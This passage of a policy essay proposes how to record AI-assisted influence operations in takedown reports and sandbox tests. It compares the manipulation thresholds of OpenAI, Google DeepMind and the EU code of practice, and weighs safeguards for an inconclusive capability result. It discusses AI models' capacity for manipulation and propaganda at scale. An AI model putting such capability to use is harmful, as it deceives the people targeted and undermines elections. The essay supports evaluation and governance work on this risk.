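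| Field | In a takedown report | In a sandbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Steps automated | Which steps the model did alone, with help or not at all | Criteria met, grouped by step |
| Human labour | Number of operators and their weekly hours | Instructions and corrections from people |
| People reached | Estimated real viewers, as a range | Simulated users who saw a post |
| Duration | Dates of first and last known activity | Simulated days until the campaign stopped |
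| Cause of ending | Suspension, public exposure, operators' choice or unknown | Suspension, model error or time limit |

Reports should also name the model and version. Investigators would often have to write "unknown", but consistent gaps would at least show which data to ask for. AI companies and platforms each hold only part of the data, so they would need a shared case number to combine it. For operations that befriend a few people instead of seeking a crowd, counting sustained relationships would be more useful than counting viewers.

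The incident reports required by the EU code are a partial template. Companies have to give dates, the affected group, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause, and record which information they lack. But these reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and concern serious incidents, such as deaths, major cyber breaches and infringements of fundamental rights. An operation with 10,000 viewers would probably not qualify. Researchers also need the unsuccessful cases, because a collection of only the worst incidents would make every model look dangerous.

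Operators also choose their own models. If skilled agencies prefer the most capable models, campaigns run with those models will last longer partly because of the people running them. Recording human labour would help researchers separate the effect of the operators from the effect of the model, though not completely.

### What the current rules require

Developers have to decide what to do about a model long before anyone collects such data, and their published policies differ widely.

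OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer covers persuasion. It now tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that the harm is severe, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its risks needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address these risks through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

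Whether persuasion counts as a risk to track depends largely on how severe harm is defined, because a manipulated election might kill nobody and the damage has no agreed monetary value. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion had not even become a research category, OpenAI's label for risks it studies but doesn't yet track. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was less critical, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

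OpenAI took up the subject again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand. This has some merit because a campaign's effect depends on real platforms and audiences, which laboratories lack. But monitoring begins only once operators have the model, and OpenAI can't watch what they do with other companies' tools.

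Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, and a representative told Axios that the company's new evaluations included human participants. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company also sets a lower "alert threshold" to detect when a model may be close. Before it externally releases a model that reaches the full threshold, it needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

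Google DeepMind also calls its threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, reasoning that manipulation does damage more slowly than some other threats and that society can defend itself. Its framework gives no figure for a "substantial" change in belief. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter frontierrisk, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

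Google DeepMind's human experiments and Anthropic's sandbox cover different parts of the problem, so a model could do well on either test and still be bad at propaganda.

The EU code is the most demanding of the three. It lists harmful manipulation, including the targeting of large populations and important decision-makers, as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. For each risk, companies must set measurable tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty and can release a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Outside experts must also evaluate the model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company can't find qualified evaluators.

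OpenAI's published text seems to conflict with the code's requirement for tiers. The code lets companies use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four named risks. But OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the version it gives the AI Office may contain more.

The code is voluntary, but the AI Office can enforce the law behind it. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For companies that sign, the European Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code. Regulators can therefore demand better evidence about manipulation, but the code doesn't specify which test would provide it.

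### Deciding on an inconclusive result

These rules have to handle results like Anthropic's "inconclusive" finding for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Under that approach, an inconclusive result would count as crossing the threshold. The EU code's safety margin and its appeal to the precautionary principle support a similar approach, though neither settles how much caution is enough.

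The main reason to act on capability alone is that evidence of a campaign's effect can take years to appear. A developer can add restrictions to a hosted model later, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded. Capability also matters even if AI doesn't make individual posts more persuasive, because it can still help a campaign reach more people.

The first argument against acting is that capability is only weakly linked to effect. Restrictions would also affect charities, small businesses and lawful political campaigns, which use the same skills, while determined operators could switch to an open-weight model. Strict measures based on an unvalidated score would encourage developers to lower the score instead of the danger, and alarming announcements could themselves make people trust elections less.

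A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on the measure. Let p be the probability that the model would make influence campaigns seriously harmful, L the cost of that harm, r the share of it that a safeguard would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguard. The safeguard is worth having if:

p > C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would cost 100 units and has probability p if nothing is done. Closer monitoring costs 1 unit and prevents 20% of the harm, so it is worthwhile if p is above 5%. Withholding the model costs 40 units and prevents only half the harm, because some operators use a rival's model instead, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 80%. Someone who puts p at 30% should favour monitoring and oppose withholding the model.

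Nobody can price damage to an election that confidently, but the formula separates two disagreements. Some people doubt the danger is real, which concerns p, and others doubt a safeguard would stop anyone, which concerns r. Validating the sandbox would help resolve only the disagreement about p.

Drug regulation makes a similar distinction. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* separates surrogates known to predict a benefit from those "reasonably likely" to predict one, which can support only accelerated approval. A developer could treat a high sandbox score as the weaker kind of evidence, enough to justify closer monitoring, limits on running many accounts at once and warnings to platforms. More burdensome restrictions would wait for results from studies with people.

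The developer could set a deadline so that an "inconclusive" result doesn't become permanent. The EU code already requires companies to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. One condition could be that a model counts as having reached the threshold if no human experiment has ruled that out within six months.
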